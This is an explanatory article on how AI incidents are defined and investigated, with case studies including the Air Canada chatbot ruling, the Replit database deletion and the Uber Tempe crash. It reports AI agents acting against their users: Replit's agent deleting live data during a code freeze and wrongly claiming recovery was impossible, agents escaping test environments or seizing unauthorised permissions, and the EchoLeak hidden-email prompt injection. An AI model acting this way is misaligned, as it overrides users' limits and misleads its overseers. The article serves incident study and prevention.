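# How AI system failures are investigated, and who does the work

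## What AI incident analysis is and where it comes from

AI incident analysis is the study of how AI systems fail in use. Its practitioners reconstruct what happened, look for the causes and try to prevent a repeat. The work resembles and borrows from air-crash inquiries and hospital reviews of unexpected deaths. Most of the field's databases, definitions and reporting laws appeared after 2018.

Many AI failures produce no crash or error message. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the reply, a traveller who had already flown could still get the reduced fare by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, applied for the discount and did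 not get it. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

Rivers had to decide who should pay, and a screenshot of the chat was enough for that. The case reveals almost nothing about why the chatbot gave that answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. If a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) composed the reply, an investigator would want the model's version, the instructions it ran under, the documents it could draw on and the whole conversation.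 If the chatbot picked from replies that a person had written, the fault may have been one outdated sentence that nobody had checked against the fare rules, which would need a different repair. Either way, the investigator would want to know how many other customers got the same answer.

Quiet failures like this have continued. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed an AI note-taker that had reportedly added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record.

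### The basic terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Some definitions also include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Moffatt phoned an Air Canada representative on the day of the chat, and the tribunal had no evidence that the two discussed late claims. If the representative had corrected the chatbot's wrong answer before Moffatt paid, the event would have been a near miss.

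A root cause is an underlying condition that was necessary for the failure and whose removal would prevent a repeat. A contributing factor made the failure more likely or worse but was not enough to cause it. In the Air Canada case, a plausible root cause is that nobody was responsible for checking the chatbot's answers against the fare rules, and a plausible contributing factor is that the correct policy was on a linked page instead of in the reply. Both are guesses, because nobody published the evidence needed to check them.

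A post-mortem is an organisation's written account of its own failure, with a timeline, causes and planned fixes. The closest thing to one in the tribunal's record is a February 2023 email in which an Air Canada representative admitted to "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

### Two definitions of an incident

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported AI failures. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident broadly, as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated". "Alleged" means that the editors record public claims without ruling on them. "Implicated" means that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system, whether or not anyone has proved a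 defect.

An event counts as near harm if the system helped set off a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system stopped it. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this test, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its safeguard worked.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines AI incidents differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts an event as an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system actually led to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be to someone's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and certain other legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so Moffatt's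 overpriced tickets would qualify if the chatbot was an AI system. Near misses fall into a separate category, "AI hazards".

On 7 January 2026, for example, a driverless Waymo taxi in Phoenix reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks and stopped as a train approached. The passenger got out, and the car continued along the tracks near another train. Nobody reported a collision or an injury. The AI Incident Database lists the event as *Incident 1541* (2026), but under the OECD's definition it is a hazard, unless one stretches "disruption" of critical infrastructure to include any train delays. In November 2026 another Waymo taxi stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego and then, according to the database's *Light-rail systems* listing, reportedly backed through a lowered crossing gate and bent it. The damage to the gate makes the San Diego event an incident under both definitions.

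Even the OECD's own monitor, which uses AI to label news stories, is inconsistent in how it separates incidents from hazards. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) labels a car's near miss with a toddler a "hazard" because no actual harm occurred. Yet the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025) treats robotaxis illegally passing school buses as an incident, while acknowledging that nobody had been hurt.

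The broad definition is better for learning about causes. The Phoenix and San Diego cars may have gone onto the tracks for the same reason, and a bent gate doesn't change what that reason was. The narrow definition is easier to defend for counting harm or imposing a duty, and most legal definitions are narrower still. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which includes near misses in its own working definition, reported no consensus as of July 2025. A year later, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found the same split in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

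### What the field borrowed

AI incident analysis takes from aviation the principle that accidents must be investigated. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes must open an inquiry to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The founders of the AI Incident Database took this as their model. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and the AI Incident Database credits the industry's safety in part to its continual self-examination. Engines and navigation also improved over those decades, so the decline alone does not measure how much investigations contributed.

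Accident investigators examine AI systems when those systems are part of something they already cover. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) concerns a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica. No comparable board investigates when a chatbot misquotes a fare.

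The second borrowed practice was confidential reporting of near misses. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own close calls in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Hospitals later built similar schemes, so that a nurse who nearly gave the wrong drug could report it without risking their job. Near misses are far more common than accidents and often share their causes, so investigators can learn from them without waiting for an accident. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

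Part of the reason is liability. Sean McGregor heads the non-profit organisation behind the AI Incident Database. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, his slides for a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, McGregor (2026) argued that companies need to catalogue their accidents and malfunctions to make better products, but that collecting this data is "politically challenging" because it also bears on product liability. He considered security flaws commercially simpler because companies already work together on them.

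The post-mortem, and the rule that it should be blameless, came from software operations, the work of keeping large online services running. The rule exists because an engineer who expects punishment will leave out the detail that explains the outage. *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, wryly describes how a post-mortem usually goes. A few days after the failure, a group meets for an hour, goes through the timeline and lists fixes. Someone may remind the participants that they are blameless, which they may or may not believe.

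In an industry survey that the article cites, 91% of respondents regarded the list of fixes as the core purpose of a post-mortem. The article reaches a different conclusion, based on three months of observing twelve engineers at one company. Much of the value for these engineers came from correcting their understanding of how the system worked, including which teams had never spoken to each other. The sample was small and the company was chosen for its high performance, so the study shows what post-mortems can do but not what they usually do.

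The same engineers disagreed about the term "root cause". Developers used it twice as often as security engineers, who used it twice as often as operations engineers. Some post-mortem templates include a reminder that root causes do not exist. The worry is that a complicated failure needs several conditions at once, and that people stop looking once they have named one. The definition given earlier still works if investigators accept that one failure can have several root causes.

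### Why AI failures are hard to diagnose

In conventional software, an engineer can usually trace a wrong output to the instruction that produced it. A language model's behaviour instead comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusted until the outputs matched examples or earned high scores. If a language model did answer Moffatt, it could have given a false rule about bereavement fares that nobody had written, and an engineer would not find that rule by reading the weights. Investigators mostly have to work from outside, changing the input or the training and checking whether the failure goes away.

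The same input can also give different outputs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so an early pick can change the rest of the reply. Suppose a chatbot misstates a policy in 1% of conversations. An investigator who asks it the same question *n* times will see at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, if the runs are independent. A hundred tries give a 63% chance, and it takes 299 to reach 95%. Ten correct answers in a row are therefore very weak evidence that a customer's complaint was false.

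Evidence about AI systems also becomes outdated quickly. Air Canada noted its chatbot's error for correction a year before the tribunal ruled. Developers replace models within months and companies can rewrite a product's instructions overnight, so anyone who repeats the original question later may be testing a different system. Sidhu and colleagues therefore want organisations to preserve the technical context of a failure, such as what users typed, what actions the system took and what permissions it had. They also want records of who approved which safeguards. Even a willing company can't always keep all of this, because a business that runs someone else's model may not see everything its users supplied, and storing what users type raises privacy problems.

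It can also be unclear whose failure it was. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a product, and the user decides what to ask of it. Each holds some of the evidence, and Sidhu and colleagues add that signs of trouble may also turn up at cloud providers and partner companies. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors that responsibility may be spread across all of these parties. The Air Canada ruling does not identify who built the chatbot.

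Plane crash investigators face some of the same difficulties as AI investigators, because pilots also behave variably and their errors can't be traced to a faulty instruction inside them. But AI investigations have an advantage. A developer who has kept the exact model and input can replay the failure thousands of times, changing one thing at a time, which crash investigators can't do with a crew. Much of the difficulty of investigating AI therefore depends on whether anyone kept the evidence and who may see it.

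### One incident and many

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish the causal analysis of a single incident from the analysis of a whole collection. Studying one incident can establish that a missing check let a wrong answer through, but it cannot show how common missing checks are. Analysis of a collection can show which harms recur and in which industries, but it requires a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories for labelling incidents by cause or by harm. It also has to rely on brief descriptions, which are usually about 500 characters long in the AI Incident Database.

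Incidents are hard to count. If Air Canada's chatbot gave the same wrong answer to a thousand people, that could be one incident or a thousand, and Sidhu and colleagues list the question as unsolved. As a working rule, the database's editors treat a new event as a "variant" of an old one if it involves the same system and much the same causes and harms.

A rising incident count is also ambiguous, since it may reflect worse systems or just more use. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which are getting safer per mile while companies put more of them on the road, so total crashes could still go up. For most AI products, nobody publishes a figure equivalent to miles driven.

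### From a spreadsheet to a field

People collected reports of computer failures long before anyone spoke of AI incidents. The computer scientist Peter Neumann began circulating such reports in an online digest in 1985, and another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, published a timeline of AI failures in 2016. The AI Incident Database started in 2018 as, in McGregor's words, "a humble spreadsheet". Its makers called the entries "incidents" because "accidents" and "failures" left out deliberate harm, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" were not events, and "crashes" was too specific.

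*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents from the collection and describes the ambiguities editors face when indexing them. By May 2026 the collection held 6,173 reports, though several reports may concern the same event.

Governments became involved a few years after the spreadsheet appeared. The OECD set up an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023 and compared more than 30 existing frameworks and laws on risk and harm. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, experts and officials worked on the wording of the definitions for over 18 months. The OECD published them in May 2024. They drew in part on the definition of a serious incident that European Union lawmakers had proposed for their AI Act. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, with a duty to report such incidents. California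 and New York later created their own reporting duties, also limited to a narrow category of serious harm or danger. The analysis of incidents has developed more slowly than the definitions, and Sidhu and colleagues still described it as nascent in July 2026.

Failures that begin in testing have made the field's boundary harder to draw. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude errors that stay inside testing, because nobody outside is affected. That exclusion doesn't cover an AI system under test that reaches a real website and does damage there. Several of the most closely investigated failures of 2026 began during testing or a company's internal use.

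## Frameworks for tracing the causes of one incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit. Replit's AI agent, a model that takes actions with tools over many steps, writes and runs code from instructions in plain English. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to the live system, but the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent then reported that he could not restore the data, but the rollback function worked when he tried it.

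The public evidence is mostly Lemkin's posts, screenshots of the agent's replies and short statements from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. Investigators have several established methods for tracing an event like this to its causes. Most come from work on factories, missiles and aircraft, where the part that fails is, unlike a trained model, either a machine that someone designed or a person whom investigators can interview.

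### Five whys

The simplest method comes from Toyota's factories. The investigator states the failure, asks why it happened, then asks why that was so, and carries on until the answer is something the organisation can change. Five is a rule of thumb. For Replit the questions might run like this:

1. Why did the data disappear? The agent ran a destructive command on the production database, the one holding live data.
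2. Why could it do that? An agent doing development work could reach production.
3. Why? Replit did not automatically keep the two databases apart.
4. Why not? Masad's published remarks give no reason.

Even cut short, the exercise leads to a repair, and Replit made it. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases within days.

But an investigator could just as well have asked, at the second step, why the agent chose that command. The only answer on record comes from the agent, which told Lemkin that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware, and elsewhere mentioned database queries that came back empty. This is very weak evidence. A language model asked to explain an earlier action composes a plausible account the same way it composes any other text, and this agent had already been wrong about the rollback. A factory worker's memory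 is also unreliable, but colleagues can at least question the worker about it.

Five whys questioning stalls as soon as it reaches the model. It also follows a single line of questions, so two honest investigators can reach different causes by asking different second questions.

### Fault trees

A fault tree can trace several lines of causation at once. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The investigator writes the harm at the top and works down, asking what would have to happen to produce it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen together, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them would be enough. The basic events at the bottom each have an estimated probability.

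In an example with invented numbers, an AI agent that edits a company's records misreads an instruction in 2% of tasks and has write access (permission to change data) in 50%, while human review misses 10% of errors. Harm requires all three conditions. If they are independent, its probability is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 tasks.

Halving the misreadings brings that down to 50. Cutting write access from 0.5 to 0.1 instead brings it down to 20. The second change reduces the risk more only because it is a fivefold cut rather than a twofold one, since under an AND gate the risk falls in proportion to the cut in either factor. It is probably also easier, because a company can rewrite its permissions in an afternoon, while halving a model's misreadings may take another round of training.

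The multiplication depends on independence, which often fails. An ambiguous instruction can mislead the agent and the reviewer alike. The tasks with complicated instructions may also be the ones for which people grant write access. The correct formula uses conditional probabilities (the bar means "given that"):

P(harm) = P(misreading) × P(write access | misreading) × P(review misses it | misreading and write access)

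Suppose the agent has write access in 0.8 of the tasks it misreads, and reviewers miss 0.6 of those errors. The probability of harm is then 0.0096, nearly ten times the first estimate, even though the agent misreads tasks no more often. If nobody knows how the three events are related, the original figures only narrow the probability of harm to between zero and 0.02, the frequency of the rarest event.

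Agents are also harder to analyse than mechanical parts such as valves, because an agent can look for another route when one is blocked. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some broke out of test environments or gained permissions that nobody had given them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If the agent in the example has a 0.2 chance of getting write access by some other route, such as a password left in a file, write access needs an OR gate. With permissions cut to 0.1, the chance of access is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28, and harm follows in 0.00056 of tasks. Leaving permissions at 0.5 and halving the misreadings gives 0.0006, so the permission change has lost almost all of its advantage.

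A fault tree also can't usefully break down an event like "agent misreads instruction" any further. Engineers know how valves stick and can test a thousand of them to estimate how often they do. A model's error rate depends on the mix of tasks and can change with the next version, so a figure of 0.02 may be out of date before anyone uses it. Researchers have had language models draft fault trees from public incident reports, but that doesn't supply the missing causes beneath the misread instruction.

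### HFACS

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) gives investigators a checklist of human and organisational causes. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for military aviation. It has four levels, and investigators usually start at the lowest, the unsafe act, such as a pilot's mishandling of the controls. They then work up through the preconditions for the act, unsafe supervision and organisational influences, so that they don't stop at "pilot error".

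In the Replit case, the unsafe act is the deletion. One precondition was that, by Lemkin's account, nothing on the platform could enforce a freeze. At the supervision level, an investigator would ask why the agent could run a destructive command without a person's approval. At the organisational level, the investigator would examine Replit's decision to sell such an agent to people who cannot program, under the slogan "The safest place for vibe coding" (quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database*, 2025).

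HFACS is hard to apply to AI agents at its lowest level, which divides unsafe acts into errors and violations. A pilot who misreads an altimeter has made an error, one who knowingly skips a checklist has committed a violation, and the two call for different remedies. Investigators tell them apart using interviews, cockpit recordings and the pilot's history. Lemkin's agent may have lost track of the freeze, or it may have registered the freeze and deleted the data anyway, and the log would show the same command in either case.

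Many of the preconditions in the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), such as fatigue, have no counterpart in a model. HFACS also covers poor training, but pilots take courses with a syllabus and instructors who know what they taught, while nobody can list what a model learned.

### STAMP and CAST

In STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model developed by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, an accident happens because people or machines failed to enforce a limit on behaviour that safety required. Leveson considers the chain of events the wrong place to start. In her model, each controller, whether a person or a device, sends commands to the thing it controls, gets feedback from it and acts on a picture of its current state. If that picture is wrong, an accident can happen even when no part is broken. For example, an air traffic controller who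 is wrong about where a plane is can give it a normal instruction that leads to a collision.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies this approach to an accident. Investigators first describe what happened, without assigning blame, and identify the safety limits that did not hold. They draw the control structure, showing who or what was supposed to control what, and with which feedback. They then examine why each controller's actions seemed right at the time. Next, they look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication or a slow drift in practice, and then recommend changes.

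For Replit, the limit was that no agent should alter production data during a freeze. Lemkin controlled the agent through typed instructions, which it could fail to follow. The agent controlled the database through commands. Replit controlled what the agent could access, and had left it with access to production. Lemkin seems to have found out about the deletion only afterwards, so feedback came too late to help. Masad announced separate databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. All three changes strengthen control, and none required anyone to know why the agent ran the command.

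This makes CAST the best fit of the four methods for a failure involving a trained model, but it has a limit. An engineer can improve the controls around a model without understanding the model, but how strong those controls need to be depends on how the model will respond to them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a simple text filter, which may be enough if the bad action had a benign explanation. A model that was deliberately subverting its developer would get around the filter, and the developer would need something more robust and expensive. A CAST investigator can't tell from the action alone which explanation is correct, and can't rely on the model's own account of why the action seemed right at the time.

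### Causal factors for AI agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt the human-factors approach to incidents involving AI agents. They sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and match each kind to the records an investigator would need. Cognitive errors result from the other two and are the causes closest to the harm.

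System factors are the agent's fixed features, the ones that stay the same from one use to the next, so a single fault can produce a whole class of incidents. Ezell and colleagues name four sources:

- Training and feedback data may be false, poisoned or skewed, for instance because users rewarded agreeable answers over correct ones.
- The learning method may reinforce the wrong goal or make the model forget something important.
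- The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may be vague or may encourage bad behaviour by accident.
- The scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools and users, may fail to pass on an error message or to filter a malicious input.

To trace an incident's causes, investigators need the system prompt, the logs of each scaffolding component, the system's documentation, and a log of the changes to data, training methods and code in every version. In severe cases, they may also need the scaffolding code and access to the model's internals.

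Contextual factors are specific to the job the agent was given. The task may be unclear or contain conflicting instructions. The tools may be broken, insecure or more powerful than the job requires. The information may be missing, false or planted by an attacker. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that normally looks up a buyer's order history but gives generic advice whenever the lookup service has hit its request limit, a problem that replacing the model would not fix. Evidence of contextual factors comes from the user's prompts, any outside material the agent read, and details of each tool: its version, its permissions, the errors it returned, and its state before, during and after the agent used it. Users hold some of this evidence, such as their account settings and the permissions they granted.

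A cognitive error is a failure of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. An agent adding payments to a website might overlook code that already exists (observation) or fail to grasp that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one was available (decision), or leave out the error handling (execution). Ezell and colleagues use these labels to describe visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that anything like human thought lies behind them. The main evidence is the agent's recorded responses and actions, together with its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. The researchers caution that this text does not always match the reasoning that produced the action.

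The categories of causes overlap. A badly chosen reward signal in training, for example, could count as a system factor or as a poor definition of the task. Ezell and colleagues advise putting a cause in whichever category is most useful for finding a fix.

The scheme was tried on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by emailing hidden instructions. Public information showed that the email was the trigger and that the scaffolding had neither caught the malicious input nor blocked the harmful output. It did not show whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the full logs and reasoning. They would also need Microsoft's change records to judge whether its patch was adequate.

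Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the exact model version and its runtime settings, and they want developers to keep complete logs in case investigators ask for them. An investigation that starts more than a month after an incident may be too late to obtain such logs. When they wrote, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored its business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for no storage at all.

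Unlike HFACS, the scheme has no category for the organisation. Someone at Replit either decided that the agent could reach production data or failed to decide whether it should, and either is hard to record as a prompt, a tool or a lapse of attention. The approval records and registers of assumed risks that Sidhu and colleagues recommend companies keep would help to fill this gap.

### The Replit deletion, cause by cause

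The evidence in the Replit case varies in quality. Masad confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data. The accounts of Lemkin's instructions and the successful rollback come from Lemkin's own posts. The agent's replies don't prove that the claims in them are true.

| Factor | What the public record establishes | What it leaves open | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: scaffolding and design | An agent in development could delete production data | Why Replit had not separated the databases, and whether any code checked commands before they ran | Change logs, scaffolding code, records of design decisions |
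| System: training | Nothing | Whether training had rewarded finishing a task over obeying a limit | Model version, training records, reruns of the same situation |
| Context: task | Lemkin reported telling the agent not to change code without permission | The exact wording, and whether the freeze was still in the text the model received | Complete prompts |
| Context: tools | Rollback worked | What information about rollback the agent had | Tool documentation and logs |
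| Context: information | The agent's replies mention empty queries | Whether the queries really came back empty, and why | Query logs, database state |
| Cognitive error | The agent acted against the freeze and was wrong about recovery | Whether it overlooked the freeze, misunderstood it or decided against it | Chain of thought from before the command |

The public record is thus enough to justify separating the databases, and nearly silent on the model.

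Secondary accounts add errors of their own. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. It also describes the agent as fabricating data to cover up the deletion, but in The Register's account, Lemkin's complaints about fake data came before the deletion and concerned bugs. The order matters because fabricated data could be evidence that the agent concealed the deletion only if the fabrication came afterwards. Lemkin's remark that he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do something follows a complaint about 4,000 fictional people in a database, so it is poor evidence of what he had told the agent about deleting a database.

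### METR's questions for serious incidents

Some incidents may justify months spent investigating a model's training, though a database that was lost and then recovered hardly does. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A misalignment incident is one in which an AI system acted against what its developers or users intended, and not merely because it malfunctioned. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

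The first set of questions concerns the scope and character of the behaviour. Investigators ask which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards running. They also ask how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether it took steps to deceive people, and whether separate copies of the model colluded. They should be able to answer much of this from complete transcripts, which record each run's instructions, actions and results, and they can interview staff about the safeguards and test conditions. METR also wants to know whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators can't learn that from transcripts, so they have to run the same models themselves in similar situations and vary the details.

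The second set of questions concerns how the behaviour arose. Investigators would ask whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well, had rewarded it. They would also ask whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably deal with the causes. To answer these questions, they need access to the training data. One technique is to have a language model read the training records and flag similar acts, which gives a count of how often the behaviour occurred in training. A more thorough technique is an ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The count takes fewer resources, but it can show only that the behaviour occurred in training and could have been rewarded, not that the reward caused the incident.

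METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. Companies have reason to hesitate, since training data is among the things they guard most closely. But Redwood Research, one of the organisations involved, reported that OpenAI gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought. Those transcripts provide much of what investigators need to answer the first set of questions, but little of what they need for the second.

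### One root cause or several

Many safety specialists, including Leveson, object to searching for a single root cause, for the same reasons some software engineers distrust the term. With AI, investigators may also blame the model and look no further. One critic quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* argues that describing agents as "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind an incident, since people had built those agents to find software exploits and placed them in flawed or permissive environments.

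Anthropic's experience gives the objection some support. After a cybersecurity incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic searched the model's training for the source of what it calls biased reasoning. It could not identify a single root cause, even though few investigators will have better access to a model than its developer does.

In the invented fault tree, the misreading, the write access and the failed review all count as root causes. Investigators often single out the one that is easiest to change as the root.

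Investigators should still examine the model as well as the controls around it. Separate databases would have saved Lemkin's data whatever caused the agent's behaviour, but they would not stop the same agent from ignoring an instruction about something else. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that agents from several developers had repeatedly taken unauthorised steps when those steps looked useful. To Hobbhahn, this suggests a persistent problem that is not specific to one company. The cause could be similar training or similarly careless test set-ups, and investigators can only tell which by examining both.

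Anthropic's search was useful even though it did not identify a single cause. It found that biased reasoning had declined across the company's production models over time, and Anthropic has some evidence that newer training environments caused the decline. The company also added a pre-release test that gives the model a misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

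## Investigations by public authorities with legal powers

The public learned very little about why Replit's agent deleted the data because nobody outside the company could demand its logs. Public accident investigators have the power to demand such records. On 18 March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 20 months and reconstructed the car's behaviour to a fraction of a second.

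### The last six seconds in Tempe

The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators built it from data that the car recorded and Uber provided. Radar made the first detection, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplied the later labels.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
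|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
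| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency registered, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg about 350 feet away, far more than the car needed to stop, but Uber's software failed to predict where she would go. It based its predictions on the usual goal of each kind of object and on the object's earlier positions. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane, and an unknown object to stay where it was. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, so each new label for Herzberg removed the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. The software never labelled her a pedestrian,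 and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an emergency, meaning that only harder or more sudden braking than Uber normally allowed could prevent a collision. It then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to step in, but the system gave her no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it would just make the collision less severe.

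The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how these choices affected the impact speed. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Immediate braking at Uber's maximum of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, since 19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22.3) is about 60, the square of 7.8 metres per second. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and quadrupled that limit.

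The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the true avoidance rate may be lower.

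### Why the board named the operator

The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet used to log the test system's behaviour, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. Records that the Tempe police got from streaming companies showed that her account was playing a television show for the whole trip. In the cabin video, she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Without the police, the board might have had only her account and an ambiguous video as evidence of what she was doing.

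The board decided that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

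The board reasoned that a system still under development will make mistakes, so safety depends on the protections around it, and Uber had removed several of them. Besides the Volvo braking, it had dropped the second employee from each car in autumn 2017, which let it put more cars on the road. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom checked the footage. It had caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, which safety researchers call automation complacency. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan.

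Still, the wording puts a distracted employee ahead of the company decisions that made her distraction likely and deadly, and it doesn't mention that the software discarded tracking data. The six recommendations are better aimed, since none is about drivers' phone use. The board asked NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, to require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to require applications for such tests and have experts review them. In the remaining recommendations, it asked an association of state vehicle officials to spread the same advice and Uber to finish building a safety management system.

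### How the board works

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the new transport department and separated the two in 1974. It also gave the board the job of judging how well government agencies protect transport safety, which is hard to do from inside one of them. In the Tempe case, the board criticised both NHTSA and Arizona. The board is less independent of politics than of the department. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and in May 2025 President Trump removed one, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

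The board does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. Courts deal with fault separately. The Uber operator, for example, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Keeping the reports out of civil suits partly addresses McGregor's worry that product liability discourages companies from recording their failures, although the underlying facts can still come before a court in other ways.

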